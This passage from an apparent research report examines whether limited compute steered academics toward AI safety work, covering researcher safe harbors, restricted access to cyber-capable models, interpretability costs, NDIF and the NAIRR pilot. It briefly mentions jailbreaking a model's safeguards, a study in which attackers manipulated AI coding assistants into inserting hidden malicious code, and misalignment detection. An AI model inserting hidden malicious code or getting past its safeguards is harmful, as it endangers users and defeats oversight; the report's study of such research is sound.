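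Before the proposal was published, OpenAI saw an early draft and extended its existing protection for security research to cover research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety, though the scope remained somewhat unclear. Stanford HAI noted in a brief on the same study that none of the seven developers examined gave outside testers comprehensive protection.

Many of the same people were still asking for such protection a year later. Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Position: In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, argued for better outside evaluation and better ways to disclose flaws. The proposal had 34 authors from machine learning, law, security and other fields. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, summarised it as a call for researcher protections and a shared system for reporting flaws.

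In January 2026 HackerOne, a security company that connects organisations with outsiders who look for flaws in their systems, launched a standard text called the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. It builds on a widely adopted 2022 framework for ordinary software, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Organisations that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorised. CyberScoop reports that they also promise not to take legal action and to support researchers if someone else makes a claim against them. These promises cover much of the legal commitment that Longpre and colleagues had wanted, but only at organisations that adopt them.

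### Selected testers

In 2026 developers began to limit who could use their most capable models at all. In April Anthropic gave about 50 partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organisations in June, from industries such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic chose partners whose software could cause a catastrophe if successfully attacked. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A typical machine-learning group maintains no such software and would not qualify on that basis.

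OpenAI has its own programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, and named the first participating organisations in April 2026. They included security researchers, software security groups and large companies, and OpenAI set aside $10 million in API credits for a related grant programme (Tarre 2026, *OpenAI launches Trusted Access for Cyber with major names*). Individuals can also apply, though OpenAI says approval is not automatic. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* offers its most capable models for security work to "vetted enterprise customers and cybersecurity practitioners". A professor of computer security might count as a practitioner, but a language-processing group that studies jailbreaks would find that harder to argue.

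Some university researchers have obtained access, mainly by building tests that the companies found useful. *ExploitBench* (2026) measures how far a model can get in exploiting known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Anthropic says that Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley of Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd built it, and that the company worked with them to test Mythos Preview. The model reached the benchmark's highest level on 18 of 41 bugs. It also did best on *ExploitGym* (2026), another academic benchmark for exploiting flaws, solving 157 tasks within a two-hour time limit. Anthropic says in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it supported both projects and is supporting other benchmarks through a programme for external researchers.

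A few university groups with expertise in software security are among the selected testers. Longpre and colleagues worried in 2024 that access depended on knowing people at the companies. Two projects are not enough to confirm that, since these groups may have been chosen because security experts are best able to use such a model safely. Neither project is a typical case of a machine-learning group that turned to jailbreaks because it lacked GPUs.

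Money is a smaller obstacle than it was. Anthropic charged Glasswing participants $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written for Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives starting prices of $8 and $40 for a later model in the series. At those prices, the imaginary exam that cost $45 on Claude Opus 4.1 would cost $24. Long tests with agents would cost far more, and even a group with the money would have to pass Anthropic's checks. Security teams and life scientists can apply through separate verification programmes.

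Groups without such access can still study the safeguards. Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5.2, which it developed for wider release, is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with safeguards that block or limit risky uses. Whether those safeguards hold is the kind of question Rando's essay encourages, because Anthropic relies on them to keep a dangerous ability from the public. An outsider with an ordinary account could look for a way past them, subject to the terms of service. Measuring how much they block would require access to both versions.

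Selected testers can also lose their access. In September 2026, ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* relayed a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic had not given the model to the British government's AISI before release, although similar American organisations had received it. If the report is correct, even a state body with its own experts cannot count on getting access.

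Governments can also withdraw access. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, over concerns that people could bypass the safeguards and use the models to find software flaws. Anthropic considered the suspected jailbreak narrow and disputed the need for the order. Outlook Business' *Anthropic's Mythos Still Accessible to Early Users Despite US Shutdown Order* reports that Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply and could not quickly separate foreign users from the rest, so it shut both models down for everyone. Some Glasswing members kept Mythos Preview. The European Union's cybersecurity agency was invited to join but did not get in, and Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos* reports that the criteria were unknown. Anthropic later restored Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations with the government's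 approval. Rules based on nationality are especially awkward for university laboratories, where one project may have students from several countries.

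## Why do university groups study the insides of small models?

A researcher can attack a chatbot with little more than an account, but explaining its behaviour from the inside requires the model's parameters, which companies do not release for their best models. Interpretability research at a university therefore usually starts with an open-weight model and a machine that has enough memory to hold it. Both conditions favour small models, but many groups have studied models far smaller than their hardware allowed.

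### What it takes to hold a model

A model's parameters have to be loaded into memory, normally on GPUs, before it can run. The usual format stores each parameter in 16 bits, or two bytes, so a billion parameters take up 2 gigabytes. The table compares the memory needed for four sizes of model with the 80 gigabytes on an A100 and the 24 gigabytes on the gaming cards that many groups own.

| Parameters | Memory at two bytes each | A100s needed (80 GB) | Gaming cards needed (24 GB) |
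|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2 GB | 1 | 1 |
| 7 billion | 14 GB | 1 | 1 |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 2 | 6 |
| 400 billion | 800 GB | 10 | 34 |

These are minimums, because the GPUs also need room for the activations. Four gaming cards can hold a model of roughly 40 billion parameters, and four A100s can comfortably hold the 70-billion-parameter model. The largest model would not fit even in the 640 gigabytes of a machine with eight A100s. A group would have to spread it over several machines, which Khandelwal and colleagues found many academics cannot do.

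*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) gives the same limit. Laboratories with A100s or H100s can study models of up to 70 billion parameters, but larger models need much more hardware, and researchers have to fit their experiments into the software that splits up the model. Storing each parameter in 8 bits would halve the memory needed but slightly alter the numbers the researcher wants to study.

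The activations themselves can take up a great deal of space. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and every layer produces a new set of activations. Vultr's *Llama 3.1 405B*, a cloud company's guide to the largest model in Meta's Llama 3.1 family, gives 126 layers with 16,384 numbers per token in each. At two bytes a number, one token produces

126 × 16,384 × 2 ≈ 4.1 million bytes.

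Storing all the activations from 1,000 prompts of 100 tokens each would take 413 gigabytes for the larger model, while the text would take about half a megabyte. The 8-billion-parameter Llama, which has 32 layers of 4,096 numbers for each token, would need 26 gigabytes. Many experiments use only a small part of this data. In the Paris and Rome experiment described earlier, the researcher copies a few activations and can discard the rest.

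Large models also have more parts to examine. Much interpretability research is a search for circuits, small sets of parts that together carry out one task. The parts are often attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones. A well-known 2022 study found the heads that GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model with 124 million parameters, uses to complete "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". That model has 144 attention heads, while Llama 3.1 405B has 126 × 128 = 16,128. Switching off each head in turn to see which ones matter would take 112 times as many runs in the larger model, and each run would take more than 3,000 times as much arithmetic. Gradients give a quick estimate of every head's effect, but researchers still have to interpret the results.

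### Taking models apart before the safety turn

Researchers were already looking inside language models when universities could still train good ones. *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science* (Holtzman, West and Zettlemoyer, 2023) cites work from 2015 that visualised the inner workings of recurrent networks, the standard design for language models before the Transformer, which nearly all of today's models use. University groups trained recurrent networks themselves, so a lack of chips did not push them into studying the insides of these models.

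The surge of NeurIPS papers that Besiroglu and colleagues counted followed BERT's release in 2018, and the research became known as "BERTology". Some of its questions came from linguistics. For example, researchers found attention heads that specialise in linking a pronoun to the noun it stands for. The larger version of BERT has about 340 million parameters and takes up less than a gigabyte, so almost any group could examine its insides.

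This work came before the field turned toward safety, and most of it had little to do with fears about AI. A shortage of computing power may have played a part, but BERT was also the most interesting model available, and researchers everywhere used it as a standard of comparison.

Besiroglu and colleagues point out that companies have their own reasons for releasing models. Outsiders test and improve a free model at no cost to its owner, and students who learned on it are easier to hire and train. A company can also steer research by choosing what to release. When Meta researchers released the OPT family of language models in 2022, they said outside researchers might help reduce problems such as bias and toxic language. Companies had therefore invited some of the academic work on their models' flaws.

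### How far the studied models lagged behind

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues measured the gap between the models that interpretability researchers studied and the best ones available. They began with the 411 works cited in a 2024 survey of the field. They removed surveys, tutorials, and papers without experiments or from before 2019, along with papers that studied only closed models, custom-built models or models other than Transformers. For each of the remaining 184 papers, they noted the largest model studied and looked up its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns about 25%.

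Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied only models that scored below 40%. A small group of papers used models that scored 70% or more. The models studied were also small for their time. In 2019 and 2020, the median openly released language model was 2.7 times as large as the median model studied, and by 2024 it was 10.3 times as large.

Some of the scores are estimates, because models like BERT had no published MMLU result and Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues gave them the score of models of similar size. These rough scores are still enough to separate models that barely beat guessing from models that answer most of the exam correctly. The review covers only papers cited in one survey, and it includes company researchers as well as academics. It leaves out papers on closed models, including companies' studies of their own best systems, so it describes only what people do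 with open models.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues infer that engineering and infrastructure may partly explain why researchers kept using weaker models after better open ones became available. They were building a service to remove those obstacles, so they had an interest in finding them. But memory alone cannot explain why researchers used models that scored below 40% on MMLU. Mistral 7B, released in September 2023, answers about 60% of MMLU questions correctly and fits on a single gaming card. A group with four such cards could have moved to a much more capable model without buying anything.

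Interpretability researchers have other reasons to keep using old, small models. Earlier papers mapped parts of GPT-2 small, so researchers can check a new method against known results. Feldhus and Kopf report that the circuit for the "Mary" sentence has since become a standard test of circuit-finding methods. Pythia, the family that Khandelwal and colleagues used for their timings, comes with saved copies from many points in its training, so researchers can watch an ability develop.

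*Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) surveys newer work that describes the parts of a model in plain language. Of the 16 studies it tabulates, those that name the model under study used models with 70 million to 9 billion parameters. In a typical study, researchers collect the text that most strongly activates a neuron, one of the model's smallest units, and use a second language model to describe what the passages have in common, such as "legal clauses". In 13 of the 16 studies, the second model was a commercial one such as GPT-4 or Claude. These researchers used strong models through an API but had to look inside weaker ones, which suggests that lack of access to internals limited them as much as the price of computing.

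The company researchers in the table also chose small models. OpenAI's team used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, but only about 1,000 of the labels scored at least 0.8 out of 1 for predicting when the neuron would activate. A Google DeepMind team studied Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open models. Neither company was short of chips. They may have picked these models so they could publish without revealing trade secrets, but the choice also shows that small models have advantages for this work besides fitting a university budget.

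### Running experiments on someone else's copy

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service that lets researchers run experiments inside large open models without the hardware to hold them. The US National Science Foundation gave Northeastern University in Boston $9 million for the project and described such access as "currently unavailable in academia".

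Suppose a student wants to try the Paris and Rome experiment on Llama 3.1 405B:

1. She writes the experiment on her laptop with NNsight, a free software library. The code contains the two prompts and an instruction to copy certain activations from one run into the other.
2. NNsight does not carry out the instructions straight away. It records them in a small file, called an intervention graph, that lists each operation and the places where it reads from the model's calculation or changes it.
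3. The library sends the file to NDIF, whose machines keep copies of the models ready.
4. NDIF runs the model on her prompts, carries out her operations at the places she marked, and returns only the values she asked to keep.

A researcher can first run the code on a small model on her own machine by changing the model's name and one setting. In a very similar example, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues copied activations in Llama 3.1 8B from a sentence about the Colosseum into one about the Louvre, and the model placed the Louvre in Rome.

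NDIF needs fewer GPUs and less loading time because many people share one copy of a model, each using it for what may be a fraction of a second. On an ordinary university cluster, each researcher reserves GPUs and loads a private copy, which takes longer the larger the model is. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed the same kind of experiment on models from 125 million to 66 billion parameters and found that the remote service was faster for those with about 3 billion or more. When busy, the service could be slower than in these tests, because at the time it handled requests for the same model one after another. Users cannot damage the shared copy, because their changes apply only to their own run.

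NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box*, as copied in June 2026, lists one machine with eight H200s and six machines with four A40s each. Those 32 GPUs serve the whole country and equal the equipment of eight typical academic groups. Each H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the eight together can hold Llama 3.1 405B. The smaller Llama models stay loaded, while the largest models, including the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1, appear to be on standby until someone requests them.

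The computers are free to use, but only researchers with an American affiliation or collaborator have access, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*. Anyone may use the software on their own hardware. *eDIF* (2025) reports a feasibility study for a European equivalent, which ran on machines at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg.

It is harder to establish how much researchers use NDIF. Its citation page listed 32 papers in April 2026, while its front page in June gave a figure of more than 110. The larger figure counts papers that used either NDIF or NNsight, so it probably includes work that ran entirely on the researchers' own machines. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* mentions more than 100 universities and laboratories without defining what they do. All these figures come from the project itself. A better test of the scarcity explanation would compare the models NDIF's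 users studied before and after they gained access. If hardware had been the obstacle, they should have moved to larger models.

The project also shows that the word "safety" fits this research only loosely. *NDIF resilient ecosystem*, a paper by the team, presents shared access to model internals as a way to make AI safer. *NDIF*, a poster abstract for neuroscientists, instead recommends language models as stand-ins for brains, because researchers can record and disturb every part of them. It lists studies of how models represent several languages and how they process sentences. The same experiment could therefore be presented as AI safety or as neuroscience, depending on the venue.

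NDIF cannot give researchers access to the insides of closed models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues urge companies to offer the kind of access NDIF provides to their own models, which they argue is possible without releasing the parameters. In *AI Action Plan RFI*, NDIF's director, David Bau, told the US government that American AI lags behind foreign competitors because its companies block the access that interpretability needs. He also asked for dedicated computing resources and continued funding for projects like his own. Although his programme supplies GPUs, he does not regard a lack of them as the only obstacle.

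### Do findings from small models carry over?

If a small model works much like a large one, a group with four GPUs loses little by studying the small one. The evidence on whether it does is mixed, partly because researchers usually study one model at a time. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) observes that most work in the field explains a single task in a single model, and that it is unclear how conclusions from toy models apply to language models in real use.

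The most encouraging results concern how models represent information. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) fitted a simple mathematical map from a small model's activations to a larger model's, then used it to transfer sparse autoencoders between the models. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few "features" from a long list. Researchers use them because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, whereas a feature may represent just one, such as references to the 1980s.

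Starting from the transferred autoencoders reduced the training needed for the larger model by as much as half. Two simpler tools also transferred well: probes, which detect a property from the activations, and steering vectors, which researchers add to the activations to change the model's behaviour. None of this should have worked if the two models had organised information in unrelated ways. However, some kinds of feature transferred differently from others, and models that share a representation may not use it in the same way.

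Mechanisms also seem to develop in a similar order in different models. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, a 2025 paper on which claims about circuits should generalise, compared copies of each model that started training from different random numbers. The copies reached the same stages of development at very consistent times, and the timing was also highly correlated between models. But according to the paper, the field still lacks settled principles for deciding which part of a finding should hold elsewhere.

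Many researchers expect circuits to be harder to trace in large models, which may spread a task over more parts and contain more backups, so that removing one part reveals little. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) argues that this belief has led the field to favour small models, and that earlier studies of scale failed to separate a model's size from its design. It compares multi-head attention, in which each head keeps its own index of the earlier tokens, with grouped-query attention, in which several heads share an index to save memory. In all three tasks tested, circuits in the grouped-query models were concentrated in one or two heads, while those in the multi-head models were spread over tens or hundreds. The multi-head circuits also changed when the inputs became harder.

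If this result holds beyond three tasks, circuits in Llama 3.1 405B may be easier to find than its size suggests, because it uses grouped-query attention. But GPT-2 and Pythia use multi-head attention, so a circuit found in either may not match one in Llama, even if the models are the same size. A small group that wants its findings to carry over to models like Llama may do better to choose a small model of recent design than to find the GPUs for a larger, older one.

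Holtzman and colleagues, then at the University of Washington, doubt that low-level findings will last. They imagine that a company releases a model with a completely new design that nobody else can afford to train, and whose abilities disappear in smaller versions. Methods built around attention heads would be useless on it, just as methods for recurrent networks were of little use on Transformers, but tests of its outputs would still work. The researchers recommend cataloguing what models do before trying to explain the mechanism. This is a scientific reason to treat a model as a black box, though the cost of training helps to motivate it, since they ask how to explain "models not everyone can train".

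### Studying the frontier

Company researchers can look inside models that outsiders can use only through an API. By 2021 Anthropic had an internal system, Garçon, that let its staff inspect and alter large models on a remote cluster. Each user needed a separate copy of the model, which Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say takes a lot of computing power. In 2024 Anthropic's researchers used sparse autoencoders to extract features from Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of the company's commercial models.

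A university group could not have repeated that work on Claude, and repeating it on an open model of frontier size would take far more than enough memory to hold the model. Sparse autoencoders grow with the model they describe. Suppose the list has 16 features for every number in a layer's activations. For GPT-2 small, which has 768 numbers per token in each layer, the autoencoder for one layer has about 19 million parameters. For Llama 3.1 405B it has

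2 × 16,384 × (16 × 16,384) ≈ 8.6 billion parameters,

and autoencoders for all 126 layers would have about 1.1 trillion, more than the model itself. The autoencoder also has to learn from a large amount of text. Running a billion tokens through the model would take about 8 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations, a month's work for one A100 at peak speed. The 8-billion-parameter Llama could process the same text in about 14 hours.

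Companies have reduced the compute that other groups need by giving away trained autoencoders. Three of the 16 studies in the survey by Feldhus and Kopf used Gemma Scope, a collection that Google DeepMind trained for its open Gemma 2 models. Neuronpedia, a website where anyone can browse autoencoder features, announced collaborations with Anthropic, Google DeepMind and NDIF in January 2026. A group that uses these collections saves a lot of compute, but it can only study the models that a company chose to cover.

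Sparse autoencoders need more computing power than linear probes, but they may not always work better. Feldhus and Kopf cite a 2025 study in which autoencoders performed worse than linear probes, which are simple classifiers that a student can train on one GPU once she has the activations. A small group may therefore do at least as well with probes when it wants to detect a known property, such as whether a text is toxic. Autoencoders remain attractive when researchers do not know in advance what to look for.

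Outsiders may also have difficulty checking what companies find. In work by Jack Lindsey, Anthropic reported signs of introspection in its Claude models. The researchers inserted a pattern representing a concept into a model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed anything unusual. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B*, a forum post, describes an attempt to repeat the result on Meta's model. The attempt failed in all 400 trials, and changing the layer and strength of the inserted pattern made no difference. If the trials were independent, the true success rate in those conditions is probably below 1%.

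The post tentatively concludes that the effect depends on how Anthropic trains its models after pretraining, perhaps combined with their size, which Anthropic does not disclose. This is one person's experiment, and a flaw in the set-up could also explain the failure. An outsider with enough GPUs to run the largest Llama could show that the effect was missing there, but finding its cause requires access to Claude's parameters.

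## What did the National AI Research Resource pilot provide, and to whom?

In January 2024 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) launched the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot, which gives American researchers and teachers free use of computers, AI models and data. The projects academics propose when they are offered computing power should help show whether a shortage of it pushed them into testing and attacking models. The pilot also complicates the scarcity explanation, because the government set a topic for its first offer and may itself have steered academics towards safety.

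### How the pilot works

NSF described the pilot as a proof of concept that would help attract investment for a full-scale version, according to insideHPC's *NSF to Launch Advanced Computing National AI Research Resource Pilot* (2024). Many of the computers were already running at university centres that NSF supports, where other scientists use them too. Ten other federal agencies joined at the start, according to NSF (2024). Among the companies that contributed, OpenAI and Anthropic offered access to their models, and Microsoft offered cloud computing. The cloud company Voltage Park says in *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources* (2025) that it is giving one million hours of H100 time, about what it took to pretrain the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.

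Cloud contributions from Nvidia, Amazon and Google were on pause by September 2025, according to *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, a set of training slides for applicants (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025). They were still on pause the following January, according to *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026).

A successful applicant receives an allocation, which is permission to use a set amount of a particular resource, measured in GPU-hours, tokens or credit. The closest thing to cash is ACCESS's *CloudBank*, which awards dollars that researchers can spend only on four commercial clouds. An allocation therefore can't pay for a student or an engineer, and the researchers whom Gelles and colleagues surveyed had asked for grants more often than for compute.

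Applying for a full allocation now works as follows:

1. The applicant writes up to three pages on the goal, the resources needed, the support needed and the team.
2. At least two reviewers judge the proposal, in rounds held about once a month.
3. A committee matches the successful proposals to machines or services, and may change the amount or the resource.
4. The applicant hears the result within three months, and setting up access takes another one to three weeks.

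The project then has twelve months to use its allocation. Everyone on it must work through an eligible US organisation, though most resources are open to people of any nationality. The team must make its results public. A wait of up to four months is awkward for a student whose whole project may last that long.

Representatives of every provider sit on the matching committee. A group that wants OpenAI credit to attack OpenAI's models may therefore have to show its plans to OpenAI first. Applicants who want only government machines can ask the organisers to hide their proposals from the companies, but this doesn't help a group that needs a company's model.

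Reviewers also consider whether the team has worked at a similar scale before. Michael and Middelkoop advise applicants to show their arithmetic and criticise a sample request for 18,000 hours on machines with four A100s each. It listed earlier experiments that took about 1,000 or 2,000 GPU-hours, but did not explain how these added up to the 72,000 GPU-hours requested. A professor with one desktop computer has trouble producing such evidence, because collecting it takes more hardware than that. In 2025 the pilot added small start-up awards that last up to three months. Applicants need only fill in an online form, with an optional one-page document, and reviewers decide within two weeks.

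### What an allocation adds to four GPUs

Chinmay Hegde's project on vision models at New York University received 50,000 GPU-hours on Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois, according to NYU Tandon, the university's engineering school. Another early project, which tests compressed language models, received 20,000 hours on Delta, according to the University of Utah. The training slides present a request for 50,000 GPU-hours as an excellent example, which suggests that this size is ordinary for a large project.

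The typical academic setup of four GPUs for five days provides 480 GPU-hours. The New York allocation of 50,000 GPU-hours is about 100 times as much and would take four GPUs about 17 months of nonstop use. The Utah allocation would take them about seven months. Spread over the six months that early projects were supposed to last, the New York allocation equals about eleven GPUs running day and night.

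A group with an allocation this large could return to training language models of modest size. If the hours were on A100s, one allocation would cover about 29 training runs of the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, or three of the 6.9-billion version, based on Khandelwal and colleagues' estimates of training time. Pretraining the larger Olmo 3 model would still take 21 such allocations.

Joey Hejna, a doctoral student at Stanford, planned to use an allocation to train robot models. He explained in Stanford HAI's *Stanford AI Projects Greenlighted in National AI Research Resource Pilot* (2024) that good vision-language models seldom have fewer than 7 billion parameters, and that his team could not have done the work without the extra GPU time. A project can therefore be short of compute even at a well-equipped university like Stanford.

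Credit for commercial models instead helps pay for testing closed models through an API. Another sample request is for $16,000 of OpenAI credit over a year to run a public data service. If a group could get the same amount for evaluation, it would cover one update of the *MedHELM* leaderboard at its highest estimated cost ($11,739), but less than half of the $40,000 that Kapoor and colleagues spent testing agents.

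### What the first call asked for

NSF and the Department of Energy opened the first call for proposals in January 2024 and closed it on 1 March. President Biden's 2023 executive order on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI had led to the pilot, and the call took over its theme. The instructions that the NAIRR Pilot published for applicants emphasise "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI" and give five examples of suitable aims:

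- testing, evaluating, verifying and validating AI systems;
- making models more accurate and reliable while controlling bias;
- improving the interpretability and privacy of trained models;
- making models less vulnerable to adversarial attacks;
- assuring that models follow society's values and obey safety guarantees.

Evaluation, interpretability and attacks, the three activities at the centre of the safety turn, all appear here. The pilot would also consider other projects "secondarily", including work on healthcare, the environment and education. But fit with the theme was the first criterion listed for reviewers, and applicants were instructed to describe how their work contributed to it. Dillon (2024), in *NAIRR Pilot Takes Flight with First Call for AI-Related Research Proposals*, adds that reviewers would decide every two weeks until the resources ran out. Applicants with a safety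 topic therefore had an advantage in competing for limited resources.

For those few weeks, the government steered academics towards safety research. But the shift towards this work was under way by about 2022, so the call cannot have started it. A group that applied in February 2024 with a plan it could finish in six months had probably already chosen its subject. The call more likely rewarded people who were already doing this work and encouraged others to describe their work in the call's terms.

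The emphasis soon weakened. The second call opened on 6 May 2024 and doubled the length of projects to twelve months. Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program* lists five subject areas for the call. One was "AI safety, reliability, security, and privacy", and the others were cancer and health, farming and infrastructure, manufacturing, and climate. Eight more general areas included building open models for specific uses and teaching. By September 2025 there were six focus areas, none of which used the word "safety". The closest was the development of AI methods that "enable scientific discovery and improve AI interpretability, security and trust". *Unlocking AI Research Opportunities with the NSF NAIRR Pilot* (Atkins, Miller and Cuma, 2026), slides for researchers at the University of Utah, shows the same six in force in June 2026.

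Safety lost its special status in the programme in May 2024, under the administration that had given it that status, so the change of president in January 2025 doesn't explain this. NSF now presents the programme as aligned with the Trump administration's AI Action Plan.

### The first 35 projects

On 6 May 2024 NSF and the Department of Energy announced 35 projects. Of these, 27 would use NSF-funded machines and eight would use Energy Department systems, according to the department's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* (2024). NCSA, the supercomputing centre that runs Delta, reported that most of the 27 got time on that machine.

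The announcement listed investigations of language-model safety and security first, followed by privacy and synthetic data. It also named projects to identify agricultural pests, build a model for the aquatic sciences and map permafrost damage using satellite images. Reviewers had clearly used their freedom to pick projects outside the theme.

NSF's director, Sethuraman Panchanathan, said the same day that reviewers had judged 50 projects favourably but that there weren't enough resources for them, according to FedScoop's *NSF, Energy announce first 35 projects to access National AI Research Resource*. If the 35 winners came from those 50, about 15 good proposals had to wait or received nothing, in a round open for only about five weeks. The article doesn't give the total number of applications, so these figures show unmet demand among good proposals but not the overall success rate.

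Those 15 or so could help answer the scarcity question. If they were as good as the winners and missed out mainly because the machines were full, comparing what the two sets of applicants published over the next two years would show how extra computing power affects a research group's choice of subject. But both sets are small, some of those who missed out may have received time in the second round, and the agencies may have favoured safety topics in deciding who went first. The winners alone can't answer the question, because each applied with a topic in mind and received computing time for that topic.

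### How many awards concern safety?

NSF's announcements give totals without sorting the projects by subject, and the number of safety projects depends on what counts as safety. One workable rule is to count an award only if its title or public description shows that its main purpose is testing, attacking or explaining an AI model. This rule excludes projects that build a model, even one meant to be secure or private.

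The table applies this rule to three groups of awards that institutions have described publicly. The first is seven first-round projects: two at Stanford, one each at New York University and Utah, and three using machines at Argonne National Laboratory, which Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Argonne to support new AI for science projects* describes. The second is the five examples in NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*, published in 2026. The third is the list of eight awards involving the University of Utah in June 2026.

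| Awards | Number | Mainly test, attack or explain a model |
|---|---|---|
| First-round projects at four institutions (2024) | 7 | 1 |
| Examples in NSF's two-year review (2026) | 5 | 3 |
| Awards involving the University of Utah (to June 2026) | 8 | 2 |

Utah's study of the accuracy, robustness and bias of compressed language models appears in both the first and last rows. The second Utah project counted tries to detect misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its makers did not intend.

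These groups are far too small to show a trend, and none was chosen at random. NSF picked its five examples to show the programme at its best, and Argonne's machines are experimental AI chips that attract a particular kind of project. A reliable count would apply the rule to every award, which is possible because the pilot posts each project's title and abstract on its website. The Utah list is the closest of the three to an ordinary sample because it shows one university's awards rather than selected highlights. Three-quarters of those awards have other purposes, such as diagnosing blood disorders and speeding up scientific simulations.

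A looser rule gives a very different answer for the first round, because at least four of the seven projects fit one of the five aims in the first call. Besides the Utah study, a hospital-monitoring project at Stanford would look for bias in its predictions. One Argonne project aimed to build "reliable and secure" models to replace slow parts of scientific simulations, and another aimed to train models on private data without sharing it. All three build models or systems. Much of the computing time went to applied science with some safety requirements, so counting these projects as safety research would overstate how much of it the government supported.

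Three of NSF's five examples would count under the strict rule. Researchers at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette found in tests that an attacker could manipulate AI coding assistants into inserting hidden malicious code while their output looked normal. A Cornell group built KnotGym, a simulated world in which models tie and untie knots in images of rope, and found that models did worse as the knots became more complex. The third example was the National Deep Inference Fabric, the shared service for looking inside large models.

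The Louisiana and Northeastern projects support the view that scarce computing power had held safety research back, since NSF says that many teams used the pilot for work that would otherwise have been difficult or impossible, though that is the funder's own assessment. NSF's first example, however, is a group at the AI Institute for Resilient Agriculture that is training a model to recognise insects, weeds and plant diseases from more than 134 million captioned images. Some academics do build models when they have enough computing power, although this group may not have been doing safety research before.

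### Could an allocation train a frontier model?

CSET, the Georgetown policy centre that also ran the 2022 survey of researchers, estimated that in April 2024 the pilot's six resources could together perform about 3.77 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second at full use, equivalent to roughly 5,000 H100s. Meta alone planned to buy 70 times as many that year.

Even the figure of 5,000 overstates what the pilot offered. Summit, an ageing supercomputer at Oak Ridge with about 27,500 GPUs, supplied 87.5% of the total, and the Energy Department was keeping it running for the pilot only until October 2024. The remaining machines were equivalent to about 625 H100s. Researchers who wanted Summit also had to propose work that would need at least a fifth of the machine, or about 5,500 GPUs. Few groups used to working with four GPUs could have proposed work on that scale.

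Most of the machines also had other users. CSET multiplied each machine's speed by the time given to AI projects and estimated that the pilot's allocations totaled about 3.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. This would have been enough to train GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, once, but not GPT-4. No project could receive more than a small part of it. The calculation assumes that the chips run at full speed without errors, so the real capacity was lower.

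The hardware has improved since. Adding up the machines that Dahan and colleagues list for January 2026 gives 1,360 GPUs of the H100 generation at five centres, along with older chips. If one project had all 1,360 to itself, and they ran at peak speed, training Grok 4 would take about 15 years:

5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations ÷ (1,360 × 7.6 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second) ≈ 4.8 × 10<sup>8</sup> seconds.

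An actual award of 50,000 hours on A100s provides at most 5.6 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations. Training Grok 4 would take about 9,000 such awards, more than ten times the number of projects the pilot has supported. The government owns larger machines, and when the Energy Department announced the first awards, it also invited researchers to compete for time on its newest supercomputers at Oak Ridge and Argonne through a separate programme called INCITE.

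The pilot let some groups train models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, which they could not do before, but it did not remove the barrier that kept universities from building frontier models. A group that won an award and kept testing other people's models might still have preferred to train a large one.

### Who got the time, and what comes next

According to NSF, the pilot had supported more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students, in every state, by early 2026, and over 800 research projects by September. Allen and Taufer give about 900 for the first two and a half years, but they include teachers. One team can have several projects, so these figures are not quite comparable, but they show rapid growth from the first 35.

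Allen and Taufer report that from 2014 to 2023, before the pilot, researchers at the most research-intensive universities made up about 71% of the users of the national machines and used about three-quarters of the computing time. The pilot uses many of the same machines and requires applicants to show similar experience, so it may also favor these universities, though the start-up awards should help newcomers. If the pilot does favor them, the extra compute has gone mostly to groups that were already better off, and its effect on the poorest groups remains unknown.

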